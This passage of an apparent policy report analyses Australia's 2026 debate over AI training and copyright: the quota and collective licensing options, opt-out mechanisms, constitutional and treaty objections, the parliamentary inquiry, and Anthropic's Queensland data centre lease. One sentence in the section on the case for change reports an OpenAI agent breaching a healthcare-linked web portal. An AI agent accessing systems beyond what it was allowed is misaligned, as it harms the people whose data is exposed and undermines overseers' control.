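On an ordinary reading, Albanese had therefore ruled out the alleged bargain, because artists would not set the price under a carve-out paid for by a fund. The speech was also hard to reconcile with a statutory licence, although he did not reject one by name and Rowland's department had included it in the consultation. The main alternative to the existing law that he had left open was extended collective licensing. A government could argue that artists kept control under such a scheme because they could withdraw, but a novelist who had never heard of it would not know to withdraw and might disagree.

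It was also unclear whom Albanese meant by "artist". A newspaper usually owns most of the rights in its staff's articles, and a record label often owns the recordings it releases, so the journalist or singer may have no say when the company licenses the work. Albanese did not say whether he wanted to change that or was using "artist" to mean the copyright owner.

Albanese also promised protection only for Australian work, but a company training AI in Australia would copy works from all over the world. Foreign authors have rights under Australia's Copyright Act too, because copyright treaties generally require countries to treat them no worse than their own citizens. A new scheme would therefore have to cover many people he had not mentioned, including most of the owners Anthropic would find hardest to trace.

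## The two government proposals of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, two months after Albanese promised artists control over AI training, Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government document, "AI on Australian Terms", in the Senate. The document contained two options for letting developers train on Australian works. Information Age reported that under both, owners who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work, and developers could copy many unprotected works without asking. The news agency AAP, in The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), traced the screenshots to the Attorney-General's side of government, which was still consulting on copyright.

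### What the government wanted

The "key principles" in the document included "compensation", "control" and certainty for everyone involved, including AI companies. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) also describes a September consultation paper, apparently a separate document because the public could comment on it until 9 October. In that paper, the government said it aimed to protect creators' control and payment while encouraging investment in data centres and AI training in Australia. It warned that unclear or heavy requirements could discourage companies from building in the country or drive their projects elsewhere.

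The warning resembles the argument that Treasury officials had expected Amodei to make in March. The Productivity Commission had found no modelling to support that argument.

The aims also conflict, because giving owners control means letting them refuse, and each refusal gives the developer another work to find and remove. Both options reduce this conflict in the developer's favour by treating an owner's silence as consent.

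### How each option would work

Information Age and EconoTimes list the options in opposite orders, so the table labels them the quota option and the collective option instead of numbering them.

| | Quota option | Collective option |
|---|---|---|
| **What the developer does first** | Signs paid deals with enough rights companies | Signs agreements with industry bodies and collecting societies, or possibly pays a central administrator |
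| **Which works it may then use** | Any unprotected Australian work, as well as those in its deals | Works in the industries concerned, including those of non-members, unless the owner has protected them |
| **Who receives money** | Only the owners covered by the deals | Owners in those industries, through a society or the administrator |
| **How an owner keeps a work out** | By digitally protecting it | By digitally protecting it |
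| **What an owner who belongs to no organisation receives** | Nothing, without a deal of their own | Probably a share, if the body that holds the money can find them |

Under the quota, a developer would pay some owners and in return get access to the unprotected works of all the others without further payment. EconoTimes reports that the slides don't specify the quota's size or duration. Those details would largely determine who gained from the scheme.

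If the quota is ten deals and 25 publishers, record labels and picture libraries want to sell, the developer can sign ten of them and use for free whatever the other fifteen have left unprotected. Each seller therefore has a reason to accept a low price. If the developer must instead license 80 per cent of Australia's commercially released music, and one society controls 30 per cent, the developer cannot reach the quota without that society, which can therefore hold out for more. Smaller creators would have almost no bargaining power under a quota of ten deals. In August, before the slides became public, Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, had asked whether they would have meaningful bargaining power alongside larger rights holders.

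The length of the deals matters because a company keeps its model's weights after training. If one-year deals were enough, a developer could sign them, train the model, then let them lapse and keep selling the model.

The collective option resembles the extended collective licence in the 2025 consultation. If it worked the same way, collecting societies would keep their power to bargain. AAP reported that owners who opted out would lose the income. That would be a loss under the collective option, but under the quota option an owner without a deal has no income to lose.

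Information Age describes the works in the quota option as "Australian material". If the government meant that literally, a company that met the quota would still need permission for most of its dataset, because most books and web pages come from other countries. The company would have much less legal certainty than promised in the principles.

### Reports of a central fund

Later accounts of the proposals also mention a fund. In a letter to Albanese on 19 October, News/Media Alliance and dozens of other rights holders' groups, citing an ABC report of 16 September, described a "safe harbor" for developers that either made "donations into a funding pool" or signed a set number of deals. They treated extended collective licensing as a further proposal, citing a blog post by the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, also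 counted three proposals but called them statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas.

These descriptions are mostly consistent. According to EconoTimes, either a central administrator or an extended licence could distribute the money under the collective option. Counting those two versions separately and adding the quota gives three options. The "funding pool" and the "statutory licensing" then probably both refer to the version with an administrator.

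The accounts still conflict over whether the administrator would hold licence fees or donations. Owners could claim licence fees as a right, but not donations. Information Age, which published two days after Pocock tabled the slides, mentions neither a pool nor donations. So reported that the AI companies offered in July to make yearly payments to a creators' fund in return for an exception, and the word "donations" may have come from that pitch. The coalition's statutory licence label also fits poorly, because owners normally cannot leave a statutory licence but could leave either of the September schemes.

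### What "digitally protect" could mean

Whether owners would have real control depends on this phrase, which could cover several quite different tools.

The cheapest option is robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site they may visit. An illustrator can use it to block an AI company's crawler while still admitting search engines. However, she has to know the crawler's name or block every crawler, including those that bring her customers. Crawlers can also ignore the file, because it is only a request. Parliament could make it copyright infringement for a developer to disregard it.

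A paywall blocks access to the page, and section 116AN of the Copyright Act already gives owners a separate claim against people who circumvent certain technical access controls. A developer that broke through a paywall could therefore be liable whatever the rules on training. Paywalls suit newspapers but would be useless to an illustrator whose website exists to show her work to clients. A paywall also doesn't clearly show that a publisher objects to training, because a publisher that charges readers may still be willing to sell its archive for that purpose.

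The third possibility is a registry of works that developers must leave out of their datasets. The owner of a picture would register it once, software would compute its digital fingerprint, and developers would remove any matching image. But the software can miss cropped or altered copies, someone has to check that the person registering a work owns it, and a photographer with 50,000 pictures would have to register each one. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories called registries burdensome and robots.txt unworkable.

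Robots.txt protects a work only on the site that uses it, so copies elsewhere remain exposed. Paywalls have the same weakness to a lesser extent. Suppose the illustrator paints the cover of a novel and blocks AI crawlers from her own site. The publisher puts the cover in its online catalogue, bookshops copy it to their sales pages, and a reader posts a photograph of it. A crawler visiting a bookshop's site follows the bookshop's instructions, which she cannot change. The developer could obey every signal its crawler met and still end up with her painting. It might also find the painting in an archive of web pages from before she added the block. She could embed a notice in the image file, but many websites remove such data from uploaded pictures, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

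The government could decide that a work protected in one place is protected everywhere. That would give the illustrator much more control, but the developer would have to identify the owner of every picture it found and check what that owner had done on their own site, which is the long tail problem again. If the government instead treated each copy separately, the developer would have certainty, but the illustrator would have little control over any picture that other people had shared.

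### Three owners under the present law and the proposals

A songwriter who belongs to APRA AMCOS has reasonable protection today. To train on her songs in Australia, a developer needs a licence from the society, assuming she has given it the relevant rights, and usually another from the record label for the recordings. Under the quota option, she would earn money if the developer chose the society as one of its partners. If the developer met the quota with other deals, she would have to rely on technical barriers controlled by the streaming services where most people hear her songs. Even if those barriers worked, a developer could still get her lyrics from an open website that prints them. The collective option would change less for her. The society would negotiate, she would receive a share, and she could withdraw if she was prepared to give up the income.

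An illustrator who belongs to no collecting society and has an ordinary portfolio website with no protection has a right to refuse under the present law, but she is unlikely to get an offer or to find out if someone copies her pictures. The existing collective licences do not help her either. According to *Collective licensing for AI*, Copyright Agency plans to extend its licence for prompts beyond news in mid-2026, but only to works that its members have authorised, which would exclude hers.

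Once a developer met the quota, it could use her pictures for free without telling her, whereas she might be paid under the collective option. The law firm Thomson Geer made a similar point in 2025, when it said a statutory licence could help owners who are willing to license their work but unable to negotiate.

The payment to each illustrator could be tiny, because it depends as much on the number of works covered as on the size of the fee. In a hypothetical case where a developer paid A$5 million for 500,000 pictures and administration took 15 per cent, each picture would earn A$8.50, and an illustrator with 200 of them would get A$1,700. If the same payment had to cover 50 million pictures, she would get A$17, and the society might spend more than that on finding her. An illustrator who does not want AI companies to use her work at all would see little difference between the options, since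 she would have to protect it under either.

A newspaper with a paywall would do best under the quota option. The paywall would probably count as protection, so signing deals with other companies would not entitle a developer to use the archive. The newspaper would also be an attractive partner because one deal brings in a large archive. Articles outside the paywall and copies on other sites would still be a concern. Under the collective option, a big publisher could keep its paywall, stay out of the scheme and sell directly at its own price, much as it can now. A small regional paper might not have that choice. It needs the paywall to sell subscriptions, and if the paywall counted as a refusal, the paper would lose its share of the industry payment even if it had never objected to training. A separate signal for refusing training would let the paper keep both its paywall and its share.

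### Whether this is the rejected exception

The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The organisations behind the October letter also thought the proposals would create a broad exception "in all but name". The Attorney-General's Department said the government rejected an exception in October 2025 because developers could have used Australian works "for free and without permission". A fair test of the new proposals is whether they would allow use without payment or without permission.

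Under the quota option, a developer would not have to ask or pay a copyright owner without a deal, and the money it paid to a record label would not help her. In one way she would be worse off than under the fair dealing exception that the Productivity Commission had raised, which would have let her argue that copying her pictures was unfair because it damaged her market. As reported, the quota option would give her an opt-out instead of that argument, and the developer would only have to show that it had met the quota and that her site was unprotected. Cash's description is therefore accurate for this option, even though the developer would have to pay someone before it could start.

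Her charge is much weaker against the collective option, under which developers would pay for the works of non-members as well as members but still would not need each owner's permission. Pocock told the Senate that the government was saying one thing publicly and presenting something else in consultation. That was a fair complaint about the quota, but Rowland had publicly raised a paid collective licence eleven months earlier.

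Both options would let a developer train on a work if its owner did not respond. Pocock described this reversal of the default as flipping the protection on copyright. The default matters because some owners never respond. By April 2026, the owners of roughly 8 per cent of the listed works in Anthropic's American book settlement had neither claimed money nor opted out, although about US$3,000 a book was on offer.

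In July, Albanese had set a stricter standard by promising artists control over the price of their work as well as its use. The quota option cannot meet that standard for owners without deals, because they would be paid nothing. The collective option would meet it only in part, because a collecting society would negotiate the price, and might not meet it at all if a central administrator set the rate.

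### The European Union, Singapore and Britain

The quota option is closest to the European rule. Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, a commercial developer may copy works to which it has lawful access, without paying, unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. An Australian quota would also require developers to make paid deals with some owners before copying. Those owners would benefit, while the rest would be in much the same position as owners in Europe.

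The EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting copyright owners' reservations, and to publish a summary of what they trained on. Neither Information Age nor EconoTimes mentions similar rules in describing the Australian slides. A summary does not list every work, but without any disclosure an owner has little chance of learning whether a developer respected her reservation. Neither side is happy with the European system. Developers struggle with its many forms of opt-out, and News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories told Albanese that opt-outs had not worked in practice.

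Singapore went further. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies, without payment or an opt-out, and contracts cannot override it. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not get around a paywall. A newspaper in Singapore can still charge for access to its archive, but an illustrator with an open website can neither refuse the copying nor charge for it. Either Australian option would leave her better off, because she could at least opt out.

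The British government began consulting in December 2024 on its preferred option, a copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out for rights holders and more disclosure by developers. It dropped that preference in March 2026. The Digital Creators Coalition counts Britain among the countries that declined to weaken copyright for training. Britain did not enact the plan, but it had not settled on a replacement either. Its retreat is therefore better evidence that an opt-out without payment was politically difficult than that Britain had decided to require permission. Australian officials may have hoped that payment would make an opt-out easier to accept. In July, Morrow had contrasted Australia's position with the options in the British consultation and said the government had ruled out AI copyright exemptions, a description that the slides made look premature.

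India is a closer comparison for the central administrator. According to the coalition's letter, the Indian government considered a statutory licence for AI training earlier in 2026 but did not go ahead after the American government, creators and the technology sector opposed it. The coalition was campaigning against such schemes, but its account suggests that AI companies may dislike paying a compulsory fee as much as authors dislike being forced to allow the use of their work.

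### What has changed since September

Rowland said on 29 September that the government was considering a broad range of approaches and favoured voluntary licensing, EconoTimes reported. It also reported her as saying that Australia was not pursuing a "broad" text and data mining exception. If she used that word, she left more room for an exception than in October 2025, when she ruled one out without that qualification. A quota with conditions could be described as a narrow exception. She promised further talks with the groups involved after submissions closed on 9 October.

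The government had still not released draft legislation by 2 November, according to the Digital Creators Coalition. A week later, *Global music industry body warns Australia against weakening AI copyright law* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarised a Guardian Australia report that ministers had not announced what they would change. Rowland's spokesperson said any reform should provide "meaningful control and fair compensation". Both options could arguably provide some control and some compensation, so the statement did not show which one she preferred or whether she had dropped either.

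According to the same summary, Anthropic had proposed its own opt-out, which would let developers collect material unless the owner objected. The company also told a parliamentary inquiry in November that it understood the government was considering "some sort of conditional approval", which it called "close to a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached". The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), published by a think tank that opposes the change, quotes the remark. Anthropic may have meant the quota option, in which the deals are the condition, or something closer to the training permit that Good Ancestors had suggested in May. If Anthropic was right, the government was still working on a way for developers to train without each owner's permission.

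## Objections to the proposals and the parliamentary inquiry of November 2026

Rights holders' groups sent Albanese two letters about the September proposals, on 19 October and 2 November. In both, they argued that the government would breach Australia's treaties and destroy a licensing market that was starting to work, in return for AI investment that might never come. In mid-November Rod Sims, a former chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, added a constitutional objection. Supporters of change replied that creators were earning nothing under the existing law because developers trained their models overseas. On 24 November a parliamentary committee led by Labor and the Liberals tried to satisfy both sides.

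### Whether the change would take property without "just terms"

Section 51(xxxi) of the Australian Constitution allows the federal Parliament to acquire property only on "just terms", which usually means fair compensation. Sims thought overseas copyright owners might use this section to challenge the proposals, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). A challenger would have to show that copyright is property, that the new law acquires it, and that the compensation is unfair. The first is easy to show, because section 196 of the Copyright Act describes copyright as personal property.

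An acquisition is much harder to show. Under High Court precedent, a law that reduces someone's rights acquires property only if somebody else gains a proprietary benefit. *Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth* (1993) concerned a law that let people copy recorded music onto tape at home and put a levy on blank tapes to pay copyright owners. The majority thought the law cut back the owners' rights without acquiring them, since the public gained only a freedom to copy. In *JT International v Commonwealth* (2012), six of seven judges upheld plain packaging for cigarettes. Tobacco companies could barely use their trade marks, but nobody else had gained them.

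Record companies lost a more relevant case the same year, *Phonographic Performance Company of Australia v Commonwealth*, over a cap on the fees that radio stations pay to play recordings. The court upheld the cap because Parliament had included it when creating the owners' rights in 1968. That reasoning would help the government less with AI, because a novelist's right to refuse training currently has no such limit.

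The quota option, under which a developer that signs enough paid deals may use other unprotected works for free, would be easier to challenge than home taping because it would benefit particular companies instead of the public at large, and owners without deals would receive nothing. The government could answer that the companies would gain permission to copy, not a share in anyone's copyright, and that an owner could still opt out or license the work to others. The government would probably win on the existing cases. It would have a further defence of the collective option, since a fee that owners' representatives negotiate looks like just terms.

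The objection would be much stronger if Parliament also cancelled claims over past copying, which neither option, as reported, would do. In *Georgiadis v Australian and Overseas Telecommunications Corporation* (1994), the High Court held that Parliament had acquired an injured worker's property by ending his existing right to sue a Commonwealth-owned employer.

The blank tape case also raises a problem for the version of the collective option with a central fund. The court struck down the levy because it was a tax, and the Constitution does not let Parliament impose a tax in a law that also deals with other subjects. If AI companies had to pay into a creators' fund, the government might need a separate bill for the payment, but careful drafting could solve this problem.

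### Whether an opt-out would breach the Berne Convention

Both letters list treaties that the signatories believe the proposals would violate. The oldest is the Berne Convention, under which member countries protect each other's authors. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, incorporates the two Berne rules that are relevant here.

Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities, such as registration or a notice on the work. An opt-out could break this rule because an illustrator would have to register her pictures or add code to her website before she could refuse the copying. Defenders of opt-outs reply that her copyright would still arise automatically and that her notice would only limit an exception to it. The European Union has used such an opt-out since its 2019 directive, and no WTO panel has ruled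 on it. A compulsory registry would be more open to legal challenge than a machine-readable notice, because registration is the kind of formality that the countries behind the convention most wanted to abolish.

Article 9(2) contains the three-step test for exceptions to the reproduction right:

1. The exception must apply only in certain special cases.
2. It must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work.
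3. It must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

A quota that opened every unprotected work to general AI training would struggle at the first step because it is so broad. The result at the second step would depend on the licensing market. If publishers normally sell training rights, free copying competes with those sales, so each new deal between a publisher and an AI company strengthens the objection. Payment matters most at the third step, where the collective option would do better than the quota. Another advantage of an extended collective licence is that governments can present it as a way of managing owners' rights instead of an exception to them. The Nordic countries have used such licences for decades.

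The clearest precedent is a WTO dispute over an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. In 2000 a panel found part of the law too broad, partly because most American bars and restaurants qualified. The United States paid compensation for three years and kept the law. An exception can therefore fail the test, but the country may be able to keep it anyway. Copyright owners cannot enforce these treaties in Australian courts themselves and would need a government to bring the case.

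The Berne objection also has a gap that neither side has emphasised. The convention protects authors outside their work's country of origin and leaves each country free to decide how it treats its own works. If the quota option covers only "Australian material", as Information Age described it, Australia could probably impose an opt-out without breaching the convention. It would then give its own novelists weaker protection than foreign ones, which would be hard to defend politically.

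The Digital Creators Coalition also argued that a fund for Australians harmed by the new rules would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which promises "national treatment", meaning that each country treats the other's citizens as well as its own. This is a good objection if developers could copy American works and only Australians were paid. The government could pay American owners too, but the money would then have to be shared among many more people.

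It is less clear that Washington would complain on the authors' behalf, since the White House believes training is lawful. But the coalition says the American government opposed India's plan for a statutory licence. It might therefore object to an Australian scheme that made American companies pay.

### Rod Sims and the copyright "tax haven"

Sims led the work on Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which Australasian Lawyer credits with forcing Google and Meta to pay A$1 billion to Australian media companies. Speaking to country newspaper publishers in November, he warned that the reforms could make Australia a "tax haven" for AI companies wanting to train on protected work. He said the companies wanted concessions from Australia that they "cannot get in the USA or elsewhere". The October signatories had similarly warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide".

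The comparison is partly reasonable, because a company can copy books in Queensland and sell the resulting model everywhere, much as it can book profits in a country where it has few customers. But a haven is attractive only if the rules at home are stricter, and Sims overstated the similarity when he said copyright law appeared to have the same effect in Australia and the United States. Judge Alsup had held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a defence that does not exist in Australia. Other American judges have been less receptive to that defence. If their view prevails, companies will have more reason to move training to a permissive Australia, and Sims's warning will be more persuasive.

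The danger also depends on whose works a scheme covers. A developer could not use a scheme limited to Australian works to avoid paying American or British authors, and it would gain little from one because its datasets come from all over the world. To give the companies the certainty they demand, the government would have to include foreign works, which would make the "tax haven" accusation much more accurate.

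Sims wanted the government either to make AI companies negotiate or to leave the matter to the courts. He said the companies seemed unwilling to deal with suppliers, even though they would have far fewer of them than the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths. This criticism is fair when a company won't negotiate with publishers and record labels, but it is weaker for the open web, where the Productivity Commission thought licensing was close to impossible. A developer could train only on licensed works, just as a supermarket can stock only goods it has bought. The disagreement is over how much worse the resulting model would be, which the supermarket comparison does not help to settle.

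His own bargaining code is a mixed precedent. It brought large publishers money they had failed to get on their own, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its Australian news deals. An obligation to negotiate would also have little effect if developers could avoid it by training their models outside Australia.

The dispute may still reach the courts. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action over AI and copyright, reportedly Australia's first (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). The firm was considering claims against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. A class action over training would probably face the obstacle that stopped Getty's training claim in Britain, because the companies could argue that they did the copying overseas. A claim about text or pictures that a chatbot delivers to Australian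 users would avoid that problem, but it would not establish whether training needs permission.

### The predicted damage to licensing and exports

Both letters predicted that a new scheme would destroy voluntary licensing. The argument is that if the law lets a developer copy a work anyway, the owner can no longer refuse and so loses most of the power to set a price. This is convincing for the owners left outside a quota, but less so for a newspaper that keeps its archive behind a paywall or a collecting society that can withhold a licence until it gets acceptable terms.

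The Digital Creators Coalition also quoted Nasscom, India's technology industry association, which had warned its own government that legislating too early could displace deals that were "quietly working". The warning is useful evidence because Nasscom represents companies that might have been expected to want easier access. The coalition was less accurate when it said Australia's Productivity Commission had recommended a three-year delay before creating exceptions for AI. The Commission recommended three years of monitoring and left open whether any exception should follow.

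The coalition argues that Australia would also damage its AI industry, because developers could not export models trained under the new rules to Europe or the United States. This claim has some basis in Europe, where the EU expects companies that supply general-purpose models to respect European copyright reservations wherever they do the training. But a developer in Queensland could still sell its models there if it honoured those reservations. In Britain, the High Court's decision in the Getty case counts against the coalition's claim, at least for models that have not memorised the works they were trained on.

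### The case for changing the law

Supporters of change argue that developers already train on Australian books and songs overseas, and that Australian law gives the owners no claim over that copying. If nobody trains in Australia, the right to refuse training there earns creators nothing. A scheme that brought the training to Australia could at least include a way to pay them.

APRA AMCOS told the parliamentary committee in its submission that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. It took this as proof that the companies had not tried, and argued that they should have to explain why. A supporter of reform could take the same fact as proof that the existing law does not work. Both explanations are plausible, because a company that can train under American fair use has little reason to buy an Australian licence, however easy it is to get one.

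OpenAI and Anthropic also make the long tail argument, which is sound for small copyright owners who are hard to find but not for large publishers. In its 2025 submission, the Business Council of Australia also asked for more legal certainty for developers.

Australasian Lawyer mentions expectations that AI could attract A$150 billion in data centre investment over the next decade. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) called copyright a "critical dependency" for AI training and the data centre investment that would come with it in *From patchwork to playbook*, an August note from the law firm Clayton Utz. In September, according to Information Age, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia unless it could get past the "gating problem of the copyright barriers".

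O'Leary's statement is direct evidence that copyright affects where OpenAI trains, but it is also a negotiating position. Ormston of APRA AMCOS replied that the companies were trying to pressure governments into ending the duty to pay "one country at a time". The A$150 billion figure is weaker evidence because it covers data centres in general, and companies can already run finished models in them under current law. To judge what a copyright change is worth, the government would need an estimate of the extra investment that training alone would bring.

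Some politicians also see local training as a source of influence over the companies, because Australia could grant permission to train in exchange for safety commitments. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that in October the parliamentary committee proposed giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting developers train in Australia. The idea had particular appeal after an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the national healthcare system in June, a breach that was not disclosed until September. But Parliament would not need to change copyright law to demand early access from any company that sells its models in Australia.

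On 28 October, the University of New South Wales published a proposal that falls between these positions. *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents Copyright Plus as a framework that would improve creators' position "without turning back the clock on AI". Ministers share its premise that Australia can do more for creators and still accept the technology. The dispute is over who gives permission and who sets the price, and a fairer deal for creators could mean several things on both points.

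Public opinion appears to favour the existing rule. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that in a RedBridge Group poll of 1,524 adults, 78 per cent supported keeping the requirement for permission and 9 per cent favoured changing the law. Support was at least 65 per cent in every age, gender, income and education group. ARIA, which released the results, has an obvious interest in them, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large margin. The poll is less informative about views on a paid collective licence with an opt-out, which falls between keeping the permission requirement and abolishing it.

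### The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

Both houses of Parliament set up the committee on 20 August 2026. The Coalition initiated it, and the government agreed to support it. Webb and colleagues counted 13 areas in its brief, including how AI interacts with copyright and how developers use Australian creative and media content in training. Submissions closed on 14 September, the day before Pocock tabled the government's slides, so most people who wrote to the committee could not have commented on the two options.

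Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired the committee with Jonno Duniam, a Liberal senator. In October they sent Albanese early advice in an open letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the letter urged the government to examine and change copyright settings so that creators would get paid and keep control of their work. Xinhua reported a milder request for a review, and said the committee had complained that companies were using Australian content overseas without paying for it.

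Pocock, who also took part in the inquiry, alleged that an adviser in Albanese's office had vetted the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. The copy supports his claim that the office reviewed a draft, but does not show that the committee changed its advice on copyright because of the review. Briskey and Duniam insisted that they were working independently.

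The final report, tabled on 24 November, contains more than 40 recommendations. In Recommendation 31, the committee called for an "easier and fairer" way for creators and other copyright owners to collect money from companies that train large language models in Australia. It also wanted strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal reports other recommendations on disclosing training data and protecting people from AI-generated likenesses. A disclosure rule could matter as much as payment, because an author who can't find out what a developer copied has little hope of claiming money for it.

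The committee did not explain how the payment would work. Its wording could fit a collective licence, a central fund, or help for owners who want to negotiate. Bansal also points out that the committee wanted both to strengthen copyright and to keep Australia attractive to AI investors. It avoided choosing between these aims by leaving out details such as whether an owner could refuse and who would set the price.

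The recommendation is also limited to training in Australia, although the committee's complaint in October was about training overseas. Taken literally, it covers only large language models, which would leave out many systems that generate music and pictures. It would not help a songwriter whose recordings a foreign company had used overseas to train a music generator.

In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS still welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. If control means the right to refuse, that finding rules out a statutory licence and is hard to reconcile with the quota option. The government, for its part, could cite Recommendation 31 as support for a new payment scheme.

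### Pocock's dissent and the Coalition's position

Pocock wrote a 69-page dissenting report. According to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he called on the government to leave copyright law unchanged, enforce it, and help owners and developers reach licensing deals. He said Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands", a sharper version of Sims's argument. He also doubted that local training would give the country influence, and criticised the major parties for relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'".

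Pocock set three conditions for any change to the law: full public consultation, detailed modelling of the effects, and the consent of a majority of rights holders. The modelling would fill a gap that the Productivity Commission had identified a year earlier. The consent condition would be almost impossible to meet, because someone would have to find and ask the owners of millions of books, pictures and websites. AI companies give this same difficulty as their reason for wanting a new law.

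Labor and the Coalition agreed that AI companies should pay creators and that the government should make payment easier, but they did not agree on either of the September options. The headline *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash*, republished by Cedar News (2026), made the inquiry sound like more of a political breakthrough than its recommendations support.

This is still some movement. In September Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, said the government should enforce existing law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders, whereas the committee contemplated something new. But Cash objected mainly to an exception with an opt-out, which the committee did not endorse, and Duniam said in October that copyright holders "need to have control over how their material is used". A Coalition senator could support Recommendation 31 and vote against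 the quota option without contradicting either of them, but voting for the quota would be a clear reversal.

The Coalition's choice matters because Labor has no majority in the Senate. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, accused the government in September of "secretly consulting on how to appease big tech companies", and Pocock opposes any change. Labor would therefore have trouble passing an opt-out scheme with crossbench votes, but with the Coalition's support it would need neither the Greens nor Pocock.

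### The position in early December

No copyright bill was before Parliament in early December 2026. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which was still consulting and had not said whether it would accept Recommendation 31. Bansal wrote on 7 December that draft legislation was expected in early 2027. Albanese had already promised legislation on his national AI standards, also for early 2027, and on 10 November he announced mandatory safety and security protections, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government had not decided whether to put the copyright changes in the same bill as the standards or in a separate one. Combining them would make it harder for senators who wanted the safety rules to vote against the copyright changes.

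## Data centre deals signed while the law stayed unchanged

On 16 September 2026, the day after Pocock tabled the government's slides, Anthropic signed a lease for its first Australian data centre. The government had not yet changed copyright law on AI training, and OpenAI had signed up for a Sydney data centre under the same law in 2025. Both companies were therefore willing to commit to Australian data centres, at least for some purposes, before any reform.

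### The lease in Queensland

Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, announced the deal in the state parliament, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). The Singaporean developer Zerra DC wants to build the Western Downs Digital Park on 725 hectares at Kogan, about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane. The whole campus would cost about A$32 billion and be the largest data centre in Australia. In October the Australian bank Macquarie bought a stake in Zerra, which did not disclose the size of the investment, according to Morningstar's *Australia's Macquarie Invests in Singaporean Data-Center Developer* (2026).

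Reuters put the planned capacity at 2.16 gigawatts, but Zerra's planning application describes four buildings of 360 megawatts each, or 1.44 gigawatts. w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) traces the larger number to an engineering report in the same application, which allows for six buildings. The larger number could also be the total electricity supply for four buildings. Oladimeji (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia*, lists a 540 MVA substation for the first building, and four of those would supply roughly 2.16 gigawatts to the computers, cooling and other equipment. Even 1.44 gigawatts is close to the 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity now operating in all of Australia, a total that Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) attributes to the industry's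 lobby group.

Anthropic has leased only the first stage, according to *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026). In the planning application, that stage is one building, a quarter of the campus. The company hopes to start using it in 2027, but the lease still has unmet conditions and the project still needs several approvals.

The deal needed clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board, according to 李's *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, a Chinese-language account of the Reuters report. On 25 November, 58 days after the referral began, the national environment regulator decided that the campus did not need a full federal assessment. Western Downs Regional Council still had to decide the planning application. Of the 627 submissions to the council, 625 objected or asked for a delay, according to Howland's *State tells council to pause development decision on Western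 Downs Digital Park* (2026).

Two days after the federal decision, Queensland's deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, ordered the council to wait 60 business days while the state considered taking over the application. His concerns included electricity supply and water security, according to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026). Zerra and Anthropic welcomed the pause in a joint statement. The pause runs until about late February 2027, which would leave ten months to build and equip the first building if Anthropic is to use it in 2027.

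### Whether the lease belongs to the A$21.6 billion plan

It is unclear whether Anthropic signed this lease as part of the tender reported in July. The timing is consistent with the tender, since Anthropic was due to choose its providers from mid-August, and so is the size of the campus, since the company wanted a site of more than 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic had also offered to share the development risk with bidders that had not secured a site, which would suit a project without planning approval.

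However, Zerra was not among the five operators named in the tender reports, although w.media does not present that list as complete. Anthropic also wanted at least 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2027, and one building would supply only 360 megawatts. The lease could be a separate deal, or the first part of a purchase that Anthropic has split among several providers.

Either way, it does not amount to the A$21.6 billion investment. If the four buildings cost the same, Anthropic's share of the A$32 billion campus would be A$8 billion. Zerra and its backers would presumably pay for much of that and recover it through rent. Anthropic would still need to find more than a gigawatt of the capacity in the tender, either elsewhere or in later stages of the same campus.

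### What the cost per gigawatt includes

The tender and the campus appear to cost almost the same per gigawatt, but only if the campus has 2.16 gigawatts of computing capacity. The table converts American dollars at the exchange rate used for the A$21.6 billion figure.

| Project and basis | Cost | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's tender**, top of the financing estimate | A$21.6 billion | 1.4 GW | A$15.4 billion |
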